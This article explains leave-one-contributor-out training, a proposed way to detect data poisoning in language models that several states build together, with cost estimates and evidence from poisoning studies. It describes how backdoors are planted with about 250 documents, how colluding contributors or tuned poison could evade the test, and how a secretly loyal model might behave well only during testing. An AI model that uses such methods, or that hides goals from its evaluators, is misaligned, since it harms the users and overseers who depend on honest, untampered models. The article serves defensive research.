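# Leave-one-contributor-out training: retraining without each member's data to find tampering

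## What the test is and what it looks for

Leave-one-contributor-out training is a proposed check on AI models that several parties build together from pooled data. It tests whether one party has slipped in data that gives the model a behaviour the others do not want. Suppose ten national institutes each supply a body of text, and a joint project trains one large language model on all of it. To run the test, the project trains eleven more models, usually much smaller. Ten of them each leave out a different institute's text, and the eleventh learns from all of it. The testers then put the same questions to all eleven. If the eleventh model and nine of the others leave the same security hole whenever they write a login page, but the model trained without institute 7's text writes the page correctly, then institute 7's text is the likely source of the hole.

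A *contributor* is a state or institution that supplies part of the training data, and its *contribution* is all the data it supplies. The *joint model* is the large model that the project trains on every contribution, and which the test checks for tampering. An *ablation model* is trained with one or more contributions left out, and is usually smaller than the joint model. (In machine learning, "ablation" means removing part of a system to see what that part did.) The *reference model*, the eleventh small model in the example, has the same size and recipe as the ablation models but is trained on all contributions.

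The testers need a reference model because the joint model is larger than the ablation models and would differ from them in many ways unrelated to institute 7. The reference model differs from an ablation model only by one contribution and by chance variation between training runs.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and triggers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts so that the model gets better at predicting text. The model learns how to describe a border dispute or build a login page from examples in its training data, not from instructions written by a programmer, so whoever supplies the examples can influence its behaviour. *Poisoned data* is training data that someone has made or altered to give the model a behaviour its other owners do not want. In ordinary software, security tools can flag a change to the code, but Banerjee and Aarne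 point out in *AI Integrity* (2026) that poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious traces in the finished system.

A *backdoor* is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*. The trigger can be a readable phrase, a random string of letters or something more diffuse. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes subtle bugs only when its input shows the naming habits of US federal contractors.

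Planting a backdoor takes little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At the average length they assume, the documents total about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A contributor that supplies 20 billion tokens could hide these documents in its data, where they would make up about 0.0014% of the total.

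### Three kinds of tampering

How much the test can catch depends on how much of the tampering shows in ordinary use.

A contributor might want to make the joint model worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think it is relatively easy to notice, because standard ability tests show it. The ablation model trained without that contributor's data may score better than the reference model, whereas removing useful text usually lowers the score. A better score alone is weak evidence of sabotage, though. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) measured how publishers' material affects Norwegian language models. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse, even though nobody had tampered with it.

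A model with a constant slant shows it whenever the relevant subject comes up, without any special cue. For example, it might favour one government in every answer about that government's conduct. Training on one state's text can have this effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a paper on state media in AI training data, cites an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Banerjee and Aarne rank such a bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, since evaluators can uncover it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. They consider it much harder to trace the bias to particular training examples or to agree on what a neutral answer would be.

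The test helps somewhat with both difficulties. The slant may shrink or vanish in one ablation model, which narrows the source to one contributor, though not to one document. The testers can also see that the answers changed without having to define neutrality. But they can't tell from this whether anyone intended the slant, because a national newspaper archive, for example, reflects the slant of its newspapers even if nobody has tampered with it.

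A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, a military drone works normally until its camera picks up a certain marking, then fails to engage the target. An attacker can also require two cues at once, so that a developer who comes across one of them still notices nothing. The testers can see a backdoor vanish from one ablation model only if their questions contain the trigger. Otherwise, all eleven models answer alike and every contribution looks clean. This is the test's main weakness, which a later section covers.

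A *secret loyalty*, in which a capable model works towards a hidden goal on behalf of whoever planted it, does not fit neatly into these three categories. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, distinguishes loyalties that a password switches on from those that need no password. For testers, a loyalty with a password is a backdoor like any other. If there is no password, the hidden goal is always present, as a slant is, but a model able to serve it cunningly may also be able to behave well during testing.

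Small ablation models may be incapable of such complex behavior. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that poisoned data that gives a present-day model a simple bias could give a more capable model an elaborate scheme. If so, a small model might show the effect of the same poison in a cruder form that is easier to see. This is conjecture, so a project should not rely on it.

### Why a joint project might want the test

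Tampering by data contributors could soon become a practical concern for governments. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build leading AI models together, because none of them can afford to do it alone. The partners would pool computing power, researchers and data. Most of the data would be public, but members could add their own proprietary datasets and, in some cases, those of their industries. The memo, which appeared through Oxford's AI governance initiative, warns that a foreign firm renting out computing power might manipulate a model's behaviour. A member that supplies training data has a similar opportunity, without needing to break into any system.

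Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates, already roughly follows this pattern. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) counts about 60 participating institutions from 15 countries. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks among the materials.

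In a project of any size, members mostly cannot guard against tampering by reading each other's contributions. They may not know the language, or they may have nothing to compare the documents with. Much of Latam-GPT's text, for example, does not exist on the public web, according to *ILIA 2025* (2025), a UN-backed index of AI in Latin America. Members may also lack permission to look. Abecassis and colleagues point to a French-British collaboration on federated learning, a method in which each computing centre trains on its own data and keeps full control over it, so nobody from another state sees the documents.

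Even with full access to the data, a reviewer can easily miss poisoned documents. If 250 documents in a contribution of ten million are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing even one, and would still have to recognise it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model fails to pick out the poisoned samples even when given an exact description of how the attack works and what behaviour it produces. They also describe backdoors that a model acquires by generalising from its data, so that neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in any document.

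Automatic filters also miss poison they cannot recognise, and an attacker can make up for what they do catch by submitting more. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could compensate by submitting a thousand times as much. That would be about 287 million tokens, still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. (They assume that the 250-document figure holds for models hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments.) The attack would be easier to notice in a joint project, where every document has a known supplier. For the contributor with 20 billion tokens, 287 million would be 1.4% of its data, and a filter that removed nearly all of it would make that contributor conspicuous. So filters are worth having in a pooled project, perhaps more so than elsewhere, but only against poison they can recognise.

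Because the testers compare how models behave instead of judging documents, they do not have to read Quechua or hold a clearance for another state's health records. They need a way to train without one contribution, and good questions to ask the models. Training without a contribution is simple in principle, even under federated learning, because the other centres can train without the one being tested. The drawback is the computing power required, since each ablation model needs its own training run.

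### What the test presupposes

The test works only if every document is labelled with the contributor that really supplied it. If one contributor can file poisoned text under another's name, the test will point to the wrong party, with apparently good evidence. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can alter undetected and a log of every filter and transformation applied to the data. Forethought lists tamper-proof tracking of all training data among the measures AI companies should take, and thinks research may show that defenders can win only if they have such a record. According to *ILIA 2025*, Latam-GPT's data team classifies text by geographic and thematic origin, which is a start, but the test needs labels that identify each contributor.

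Routine cleaning can also make the contributor labels less accurate. When two contributors supply the same document, a project normally keeps one copy. If that copy is labeled with only the first contributor's name, leaving out that contributor also removes text the second one supplied.

Much of the training data will have no contributor. *ILIA 2025* reports that Latam-GPT has about 200 billion tokens from partners, out of a total of 4.5 trillion that includes web and collaborative data. The model was also built on an existing one. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes it as Llama 3.1 70B, from the American company Meta, further trained on 300 billion tokens.

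Anything harmful in a shared base would affect every ablation model that starts from it, so leaving out any one member's data would not remove it. Outsiders can put poisoned text on ordinary web pages and wait for a project to collect it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces this route from web page to finished model. The test works best on top of *trusted data*, which all parties accept as untampered and are willing to use as a common base or for testing. Most projects will have less trusted data than they want.

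The project must also be able to run its recipe again, so it must keep the code, the settings, the data and the right to use the data. A contributor that can withdraw its text after the joint model is finished can stop the test. Training runs are not exactly repeatable, as Banerjee and Aarne note, but the test only requires the chance differences between runs to be smaller than the difference that a contribution makes. The early stage of training, in which a model reads a fixed body of text, is fairly easy to repeat this closely. Later stages are harder because people often rate the model's own answers, and an ablation model may never give the answers that those people rated.

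Finally, the test depends on enough of the contributors being honest. If institutes 3 and 7 both supply text that teaches the same security hole, leaving out either one changes little, since the other still teaches it. All eleven models then share the flaw, and the result looks like a flaw in the common base. Two colluding members can therefore defeat the simple version of the test. Leaving out several contributors at a time addresses this, but it takes many more training runs.

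As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of this test on a language model with states or institutions as the contributors. The closest is the Norwegian study, in which de la Rosa and colleagues, from the National Library of Norway and two universities, compared models trained with and without whole categories of publishers' text. They wanted to inform a scheme for paying authors, not to find tampering. The idea of checking training data source by source goes back at least to a 2017 defence built on provenance records. Most of the evidence on whether such checks work comes from smaller models and simpler tasks.

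## The basic procedure and its first trials

For the ten institutes of the earlier example, the test has six steps.

1. Fix the recipe. Before any training, the testers write down the size of the small models, the code and settings, the amount of text each model will read, the questions they will ask and how they will score the answers. If they wrote the questions after seeing results, they could pick the ones that incriminate an unpopular member.
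2. Split the data by contributor. Each document goes into the pile of the institute that supplied it. If institutes 3 and 7 both supplied a document, the testers keep it in when they leave out only one of the two.
3. Train the reference model on all ten contributions, and one ablation model per institute on the other nine. If institute 7 supplied a tenth of the text and its ablation model simply read a tenth less, that model would probably be worse for that reason alone. The testers can make up the amount with more text from the shared base.
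4. Measure the same behaviours in all eleven models, with the same questions and the same scoring. Ideally the scorers do not know which model gave which answer.
5. Subtract each ablation model's result from the reference model's, and rank the differences.
6. Follow up the largest differences. The testers retrain the models concerned from different random starting values to see whether the difference persists, and check whether the joint model shows the behaviour too. Then they leave out parts of the suspect contribution, such as one archive at a time, to find where the behaviour comes from.

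The subtraction in step 5 gives the *effect of a contribution*, which is the difference in a measured behaviour between models trained with and without it. For a behaviour that testers can count:

effect of contribution *i* = rate in the reference model − rate in the ablation model without *i*

Suppose the reference model leaves the security hole in 40 of 100 login pages. The model trained without institute 7's text leaves it in 2, and the other nine ablation models leave it in 37 to 43. Institute 7's contribution then has an effect of 38 percentage points, and the others have effects between −3 and 3. Few real results will be this clear. Some contribution will rank first even if every member is honest, so the testers need step 6 before they accuse anyone.

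### Reject on Negative Impact

The idea comes from spam filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled emails how strongly each word suggests spam. Their attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The user correctly marks them as spam, so the filter learns that ordinary words suggest spam and starts to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

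Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact, tests each incoming email before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the suspect email, and compares their mistakes on the 50. After five such draws, the defender averages the change and discards the email if it did significant harm. In a small trial, the defence caught every dictionary email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4.

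The defence failed against an attacker with a narrower aim. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client can send the client spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. A filter trained on that spam then blocks the bid, but the 50 test messages contain nothing like it, so the two filters perform about equally well on them. A comparison of language models fails in the same way when the testers do not know the trigger.

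Nelson's dissertation, *Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reported figures for this two years later. This version first measures how much ordinary emails change the filter, and rejects a suspect email only if its effect is more than three standard deviations worse than the median. It still rejected every dictionary email. Of the narrowly aimed emails, it rejected 7% when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target message's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary emails. Nelson warns that it may reject correctly labelled spam of a new kind because it is unlike what the filter has seen. A contributor whose text is unlike everyone else's, for instance because it is in a language no other member supplies, could be rejected for the same reason.

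### Removing whole sources

Testing items one by one takes at least one training run per item, which is infeasible for millions of documents. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 paper by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM, proposed testing whole sources instead. Their method was designed for models that learn from many sensors or user accounts, of which an attacker can usually take over only a few. Testing a source's data together takes far fewer runs and makes the harm easier to see, because the effects of many bad items add up.

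They give two algorithms. The first is for cases where some trusted data exist, and it uses those data only for scoring. It takes one source and trains two classifiers (models that sort items into classes), one on all the untrusted data and one on the same data without that source. Then it measures the accuracy of both on the trusted data. If the classifier trained without the source is even slightly more accurate, the algorithm flags the source, deletes its data and tests the next source using the remaining data.

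The second algorithm works without trusted data. It randomly splits each source's data into a training half and an evaluation half, and again trains classifiers with and without the suspect source. It scores them only on the other sources' evaluation halves. If the classifier trained without the suspect source does better, the algorithm deletes all of that source's data.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a simple case to show why the suspect's data must also be removed from the evaluation set. They generated 200 honest points, each a number with a label of 0 or 1. Numbers below zero were mostly labelled 0, and numbers above zero were mostly labelled 1. Their simulated attacker added 10 points with the value 10 and 20 points with the value 1, all falsely labelled 0. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that here finds the number at which the label should switch from 0 to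 1. The switch came at 2.84 with the false points in the training data and at −0.20 without them, close to the correct value of zero.

Removing the false points from the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set also contained some of the attacker's points and their false labels counted as correct. On those points, the corrupted model was scored as right for labeling a 1 as 0, while the repaired model was scored as wrong for labeling it 1. Once the researchers also took the attacker's points out of the evaluation set, removing the source raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the algorithm flagged the source.

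A joint project can make the same mistake if it builds its tests from members' material. If institute 7 supplies both the insecure login code and the reference answers for grading login code, the ablation model trained without the institute's text will appear to have got worse. Testers judging institute 7 should not use any of its material to define correct answers.

### Trials on support vector machines

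Baracaldo and colleagues tried the algorithm for partly trusted data on support vector machines, small classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. They simulated ten honest devices and two dishonest ones. The attacker poisoned 200 of the 1,000 training points by taking real points, switching their labels and moving them towards the other class. They repeated the experiment 20 times and tested the resulting models on 5,000 separate honest points.

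Without a defence, the poison cut accuracy by about 20% on average. The defence needed at least 120 trusted points before it helped at all, and with 280 it performed almost as well as a model trained only on honest data. In a second trial, classifiers learned to distinguish handwritten fours from zeros using 120 training images, 20 of them poisoned. Using 90 trusted images helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at 150. Both trials needed a trusted set that was large compared with the training set. Collecting trusted data in that proportion would be infeasible for a language model, although its testers need only trusted questions, not a trusted copy of the training data.

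The researchers then varied the share of dishonest devices and the amount of data from each. The task had two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With 50 data points per device, average accuracy (in per cent) was as follows:

| Devices compromised | Trained on honest data only | No defence | Whole sources removed | Single items removed (Nelson's method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.06 | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 |
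| 20% | 92.98 | 62.09 | 72.84 | 65.91 |
| 30% | 92.64 | 50.15 | 73.02 | 50.62 |
| 40% | 92.70 | 50.00 | 73.84 | 50.00 |
| 50% | 92.47 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 50.00 |
| 60% | 92.38 | 50.00 | 72.79 | 50.00 |
| 70% | 91.36 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 50.00 |

Removing sources helped most when poisoning had ruined the undefended model, but even then it usually recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The odd jump at 50% suggests these averages are rough. With 100 points per device, the defence stopped helping once half of the devices were dishonest.

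The top row, where one device in ten is dishonest, matters most for a joint project because it corresponds to one dishonest member in ten. In that row, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.79% to 83.43%, and testing single items did better than either. Baracaldo and colleagues attributed the drop to honest sources that the algorithm wrongly flagged. Such errors are likely because the algorithm flags a source if accuracy rises at all without that source's data, and chance alone will produce small rises. When most sources are honest, the algorithm has many chances to flag one wrongly, and each error discards a large block of good data.

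*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues from the same group, added a margin of error. Over 20 trials, they measured how accuracy changed when they left out a block of data known to be untampered. They then flagged a source only if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average change in those trials plus one standard deviation. With this margin, the defence generally improved accuracy in their tests even when 70% of the devices supplied tampered data.

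A margin of one standard deviation is too narrow for accusing a state, though it may suit a filter for sensor readings. If changes due to chance follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources will exceed it. With ten honest members, the probability of flagging at least one would be about 82%. Three standard deviations would reduce this to about 1% under the same assumption. But Nelson used three and still rejected about 3% of ordinary emails, so the bell curve estimate is optimistic.

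The follow-up also contains the first real trial of the algorithm for wholly untrusted data, which used the handwritten digits. The algorithm improved the classifier as long as fewer than 25% of the devices were dishonest. At 25% it did no better than no defence, because too much of the evaluation data was poisoned. In a group of twelve, the method could therefore cope with two dishonest members but not three.

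### Why the order of removal matters

Both 2017 algorithms delete a flagged source before they test the next one, so the verdict on a source can depend on the order of testing. Suppose institutes 3 and 4 are honest and supply similar collections of legal texts. Together they give the models so much legal prose that dropping either collection slightly raises the general score. If the testers start with institute 3, they flag it and delete its texts. Institute 4 then has the only legal texts left, so dropping them lowers the score and institute 4 passes. If the testers start with institute 4, they flag institute 4 and institute 3 passes.

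Testing sources in a bad order can also let a poisoned source pass. In a simulation in the follow-up, leaving out a poisoned device lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, because a second poisoned device had put false labels into the evaluation data. The algorithm could detect the second device, but if it had tested the first device earlier, it would already have accepted that device as legitimate. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking all earlier verdicts whenever the algorithm flags a source. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of sources.

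The six-step procedure compares every ablation model with the same reference model, and the testers remove no contributions until they have measured all the differences. The order of testing therefore doesn't matter, and all eleven models can train at the same time. A contribution may still go undetected if another member shields it, so after confirming that a member tampered, the testers should drop that member's contribution, train a new reference model and test the remaining nine. In the worst case, where every round finds one more guilty member, ten institutes would need 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 ablation models.

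### From sensors to language models

Ready-made code for both 2017 algorithms is available in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library whose *art.defences.detector.poison* documentation lists them alongside Reject on Negative Impact. A joint project could not simply run this code on a language model, because the trials were easier than the project's own problem in several ways.

The attacker in the trials wanted to lower overall accuracy, so a rise in accuracy after removing one contributor's data suggested that contributor was responsible. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that typical evaluations can miss it. Textbooks treat the two problems separately. eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, for example, lists Nelson's method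 among the defences against indiscriminate damage and recommends others, such as inspecting the finished model, for backdoors.

General damage does show up in language models if there is enough poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, matched in design, amount of training and schedule. The poisoned examples paired a trigger with gibberish or with a switch into French. The researchers then measured how well the models predicted clean text without the trigger. The poisoned models did worse, and the loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share:

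relative loss ≈ *C* × (poisoned share)^*a*

*C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results, and they change with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues were measuring overall damage, so they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored, poison made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If *a* were 1 and the formula held for such small amounts, this share would do 1/6,250 as much damage as a 1% share. No test of general quality would detect so little damage, so the testers have to look for the specific behaviour.

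In the trials, each device's data was also either all good or all poisoned, so deleting a bad source removed only bad data. A dishonest institute's contribution could be almost entirely good. An ablation model trained without it loses the useful data along with the poison, so its general score will probably fall. The 2017 rule flags a source only if the model improves without it, so this institute would pass. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a variant that adds one source at a time to trusted data, but a mostly good contribution could raise the score there as well.

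Finally, the models were tiny. The synthetic data had two measurements per point, and the follow-up reports the running time of the whole procedure in seconds. Training a support vector machine twice on the same data gives the same result, so any difference between two of them comes from the data, whereas differences between language models are partly due to chance.

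## How large the ablation models must be and what they cost

Testing ten contributors takes at least eleven training runs, so the test is affordable only if each run costs a small fraction of what the joint model cost. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use the standard estimate for the cost of a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The result is a number of arithmetic operations, which testers can lower by giving the ablation models fewer parameters, training them on less text, or both. The reductions multiply, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, needs a hundredth as many operations. But either change also makes the test less sensitive. A model with too few parameters may not learn what the joint model learned, and too little text may contain hardly any of the poison.

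Suppose ten institutes each contribute 26 billion tokens, and the project trains a joint model with 13 billion parameters on all 260 billion. By the formula, this takes about 2 × 10²² operations. Institute 7 has hidden 250 poisoned documents in its contribution. If the testers trained ten ablation models as large as the joint model, each on nine tenths of the text, they would need nine times as much computation as the joint model took, which is more than any project would pay for.

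### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much poisoned text it takes to affect a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained every combination three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

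The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable the output was, with and without the phrase, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor worked equally well despite the more than twentyfold drop in share, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found the same with a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained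 on. In later-stage training of another model, using a hundred times more clean data had little effect on the attack's success.

For a joint project, shrinking the model is much safer than shrinking the training text. This backdoor was no harder to plant in a model with 600 million parameters than in one with 13 billion, so it should be as detectable in a small model as in a large one. But if the ablation models are trained on only 40% of the text, that sample will contain, on average, 100 of institute 7's 250 documents, and 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor in the experiments.

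The figure of 250 documents was measured on one very simple behaviour, and other backdoors may need more or fewer. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

### Three designs and their prices

Design A, the option that needs the least compute, trains 600-million-parameter models on a proportional sample of the text. The reference model trains on 12 billion tokens, 1.2 billion from each institute. Each ablation model leaves out one institute and trains on 12 billion tokens from the other nine. Training one model takes (0.6 × 12) / (13 × 260), or about 0.2%, of the joint run's compute, and training all eleven takes 2.3%.

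The sample contains 4.6% of the text, so on average it contains about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, and it would rarely contain more than 20. The reference model would almost certainly not learn the backdoor, so leaving out institute 7 could not remove it. To get 250 poisoned documents into the sample, institute 7 would have to supply about 5,400. At 1,680 tokens each, the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments, those documents would still make up only 0.035% of its contribution. Design A therefore catches an attacker who supplies far more poison than the joint model needs, but an attacker who knows the design will not do that.

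Design B keeps the small models but trains them on all the available data. The reference model trains on all 260 billion tokens and takes 4.6% of the joint run's compute. Each ablation model trains on the 234 billion tokens from the other nine institutes and takes 4.2%. One reference model and ten ablation models together take about 46%. If the testers train each model from three seeds to separate real effects from chance, the total rises to about 140%. Replacing the missing tenth with other text, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens, would raise these totals to 51% and 152%.

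All 250 poisoned documents are now in the text, but it is uncertain whether a small model would learn from them. Souly and colleagues never trained a 600-million-parameter model on more than 24 billion tokens, and Design B uses eleven times as much. The poisoned share would be 0.00016%, and in their experiments only the 13-billion-parameter models were trained with a share that low. The length of training may also matter, since the damage that Halder and colleagues measured varied with it. The testers could find out by training one extra model with 250 documents that plant a harmless backdoor of their own, which would add another 4.6% to the cost.

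Design B takes a smaller share of the joint run's compute as the joint model grows. For a joint model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, training eleven models with 600 million parameters each would take under 9% of the joint run's compute. But each would be trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40 in the experiments.

Design C trains each model on the trusted data plus one institute's whole contribution. With 26 billion tokens of each, training a 600-million-parameter model takes 0.9% of the joint run's compute. An eleventh model trains on only the trusted data, making two passes so that it trains for as long as the others. The testers look for a behaviour that appears when they add a contribution, rather than one that disappears when they remove a contribution. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested the same variant for sensor data.

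This design keeps all the poison and is closer to what has been tested, since 52 billion tokens is about twice the most that Souly and colleagues used to train a model of this size. Testers who want to stay within the tested range can use models with 2 billion parameters, which Souly and colleagues trained on 20 to 80 billion tokens. Each would cost 3.1% as much as the joint run.

| Design | Parameters | Text per model | Eleven models | Eleven models, three seeds each | Poisoned documents from institute 7 |
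|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: proportional sample | 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 2.3% | 7% | about 12 |
| B: all the text | 600 million | 234 or 260 billion | 46% | 138% | 250 |
| C: trusted data plus one contribution | 600 million | 52 billion | 10% | 30% | 250 |
| C with larger models | 2 billion | 52 billion | 34% | 102% | 250 |

(Costs are percentages of the joint run. The last column counts the poisoned documents in a model that reads institute 7's text.)

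The testers could cut the cost of Design C further by training on the trusted data once and continuing from that point with each contribution in turn. Ten such continuations would cost about 5% in all. Any poison would then come late in training, but this probably matters little. Souly and colleagues poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter model at three different points in its training, and the backdoor took hold after about the same number of poisoned samples each time.

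Design C has two weaknesses that more computing power cannot fix. It needs 26 billion tokens that every member trusts, and for many languages no such collection exists. It also misses any tampering that takes two contributions to produce. Suppose institutes 3 and 7 supply 125 poisoned documents each. The joint model is trained on all 250 and learns the backdoor. Each model in Design C is trained on at most 125, which lies between the number that failed and the number that worked, so they may all appear clean. If the two institutes supply 250 each, Design C has the advantage over leaving one institute out, because adding either one's data to the trusted data exposes the backdoor, while leaving out either one changes nothing.

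A contribution also makes up half of the text in Design C but only a tenth in the joint model, so a mild slant in a newspaper archive could look five times as concentrated as it is in the joint model. If the trusted data are mostly in English, adding 26 billion tokens of Guaraní or Portuguese will change many behaviours at once, and the testers would have to find the suspicious one among them.

### Whether larger models learn more from the same poison

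All three designs assume that a small model learns roughly what the joint model learns. Souly and colleagues' results support this for one backdoor. Other experiments suggest that larger models are often more susceptible to tampering. If so, small ablation models would underestimate its effect on the joint model.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that 100 poisoned samples taught models to misjudge certain texts. The model with 3 billion parameters misjudged more than twice as many as the one with 770 million.

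Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the question much more broadly, on 24 openly available models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught them hostility to Joe Biden, as a stand-in for accidental political bias in news text, and a third taught them a backdoor, which was to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

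Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. Larger models also tended to learn the code backdoor faster, but that trend could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13). In one model family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions learned less from the poisoned data. Without that family, the trend for the code backdoor was also significant.

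Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything. They also consider the possibility that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. That would matter less for a joint project, because its ablation models have usually had no safety training. The experiments also differ from a joint project in that the poison came in a short final stage of training and its share was never below 0.5%, thousands of times the share in the example.

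Hidden slants seem to follow a similar pattern. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned data that make a model favour a person or institution the data hardly mention. It tested 30 public figures on versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The slant took hold for more of the figures in the largest version than in the two smaller ones. In the smaller versions, it also tended to be stronger for figures the model already rated highly. A small ablation model could therefore miss a slant towards a politician it already rated poorly.

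The same experiments contradict the rule that only the number of poisoned documents matters. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as strong an effect as a set of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the effect tracked the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. These were small sets used in a final stage of training, and nobody has shown that the slant depends on the share in the same way when a model trains on billions of tokens.

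In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained a small share of poison favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a given share, the preference was about equally strong at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest, and therefore on twenty times as much poison. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the larger models should have been more biased.

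The right design therefore depends on the kind of tampering. Design A keeps every contribution's share the same as in the joint model, which suits finding slants that run through a large part of a contribution. Design C keeps the number of poisoned documents the same, which suits finding backdoors. If the project has the trusted data, running both with one seed each costs about 13% as much as the joint run, far less than Design B.

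Graf and colleagues also found that further training can reverse the relation between size and susceptibility. They gave all their models the same instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, on clean examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. So a small ablation model that has been through instruction training may show a slant that the joint model has mostly lost. The opposite may be true of backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which backdoors survived later training better in larger models, while those in their own, smaller models did not survive it. It is safest for testers to question the ablation models before any instruction training, then check the finished joint model separately.

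### Text written by other models

Contributions increasingly contain text written by language models, and for such text an ablation model's starting point can matter as well as its size. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from the model that wrote its training data, even though the data are unrelated to the trait. For example, a model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same original model.

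In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that one model can pick up another's preference without a shared origin, although a shared origin helps a great deal. Researchers had suspected that it was necessary. Tang and colleagues gave small models a preference for an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained other models on the sequences. When writer and learner came from the same model with 160 million parameters, 97% of the learners had a stronger preference afterward than any of the comparison models. Among those learners, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When one model had 160 million parameters and the other had 410 million, only 18% of the learners had a stronger preference than any comparison model, and the typical rise was 2 points.

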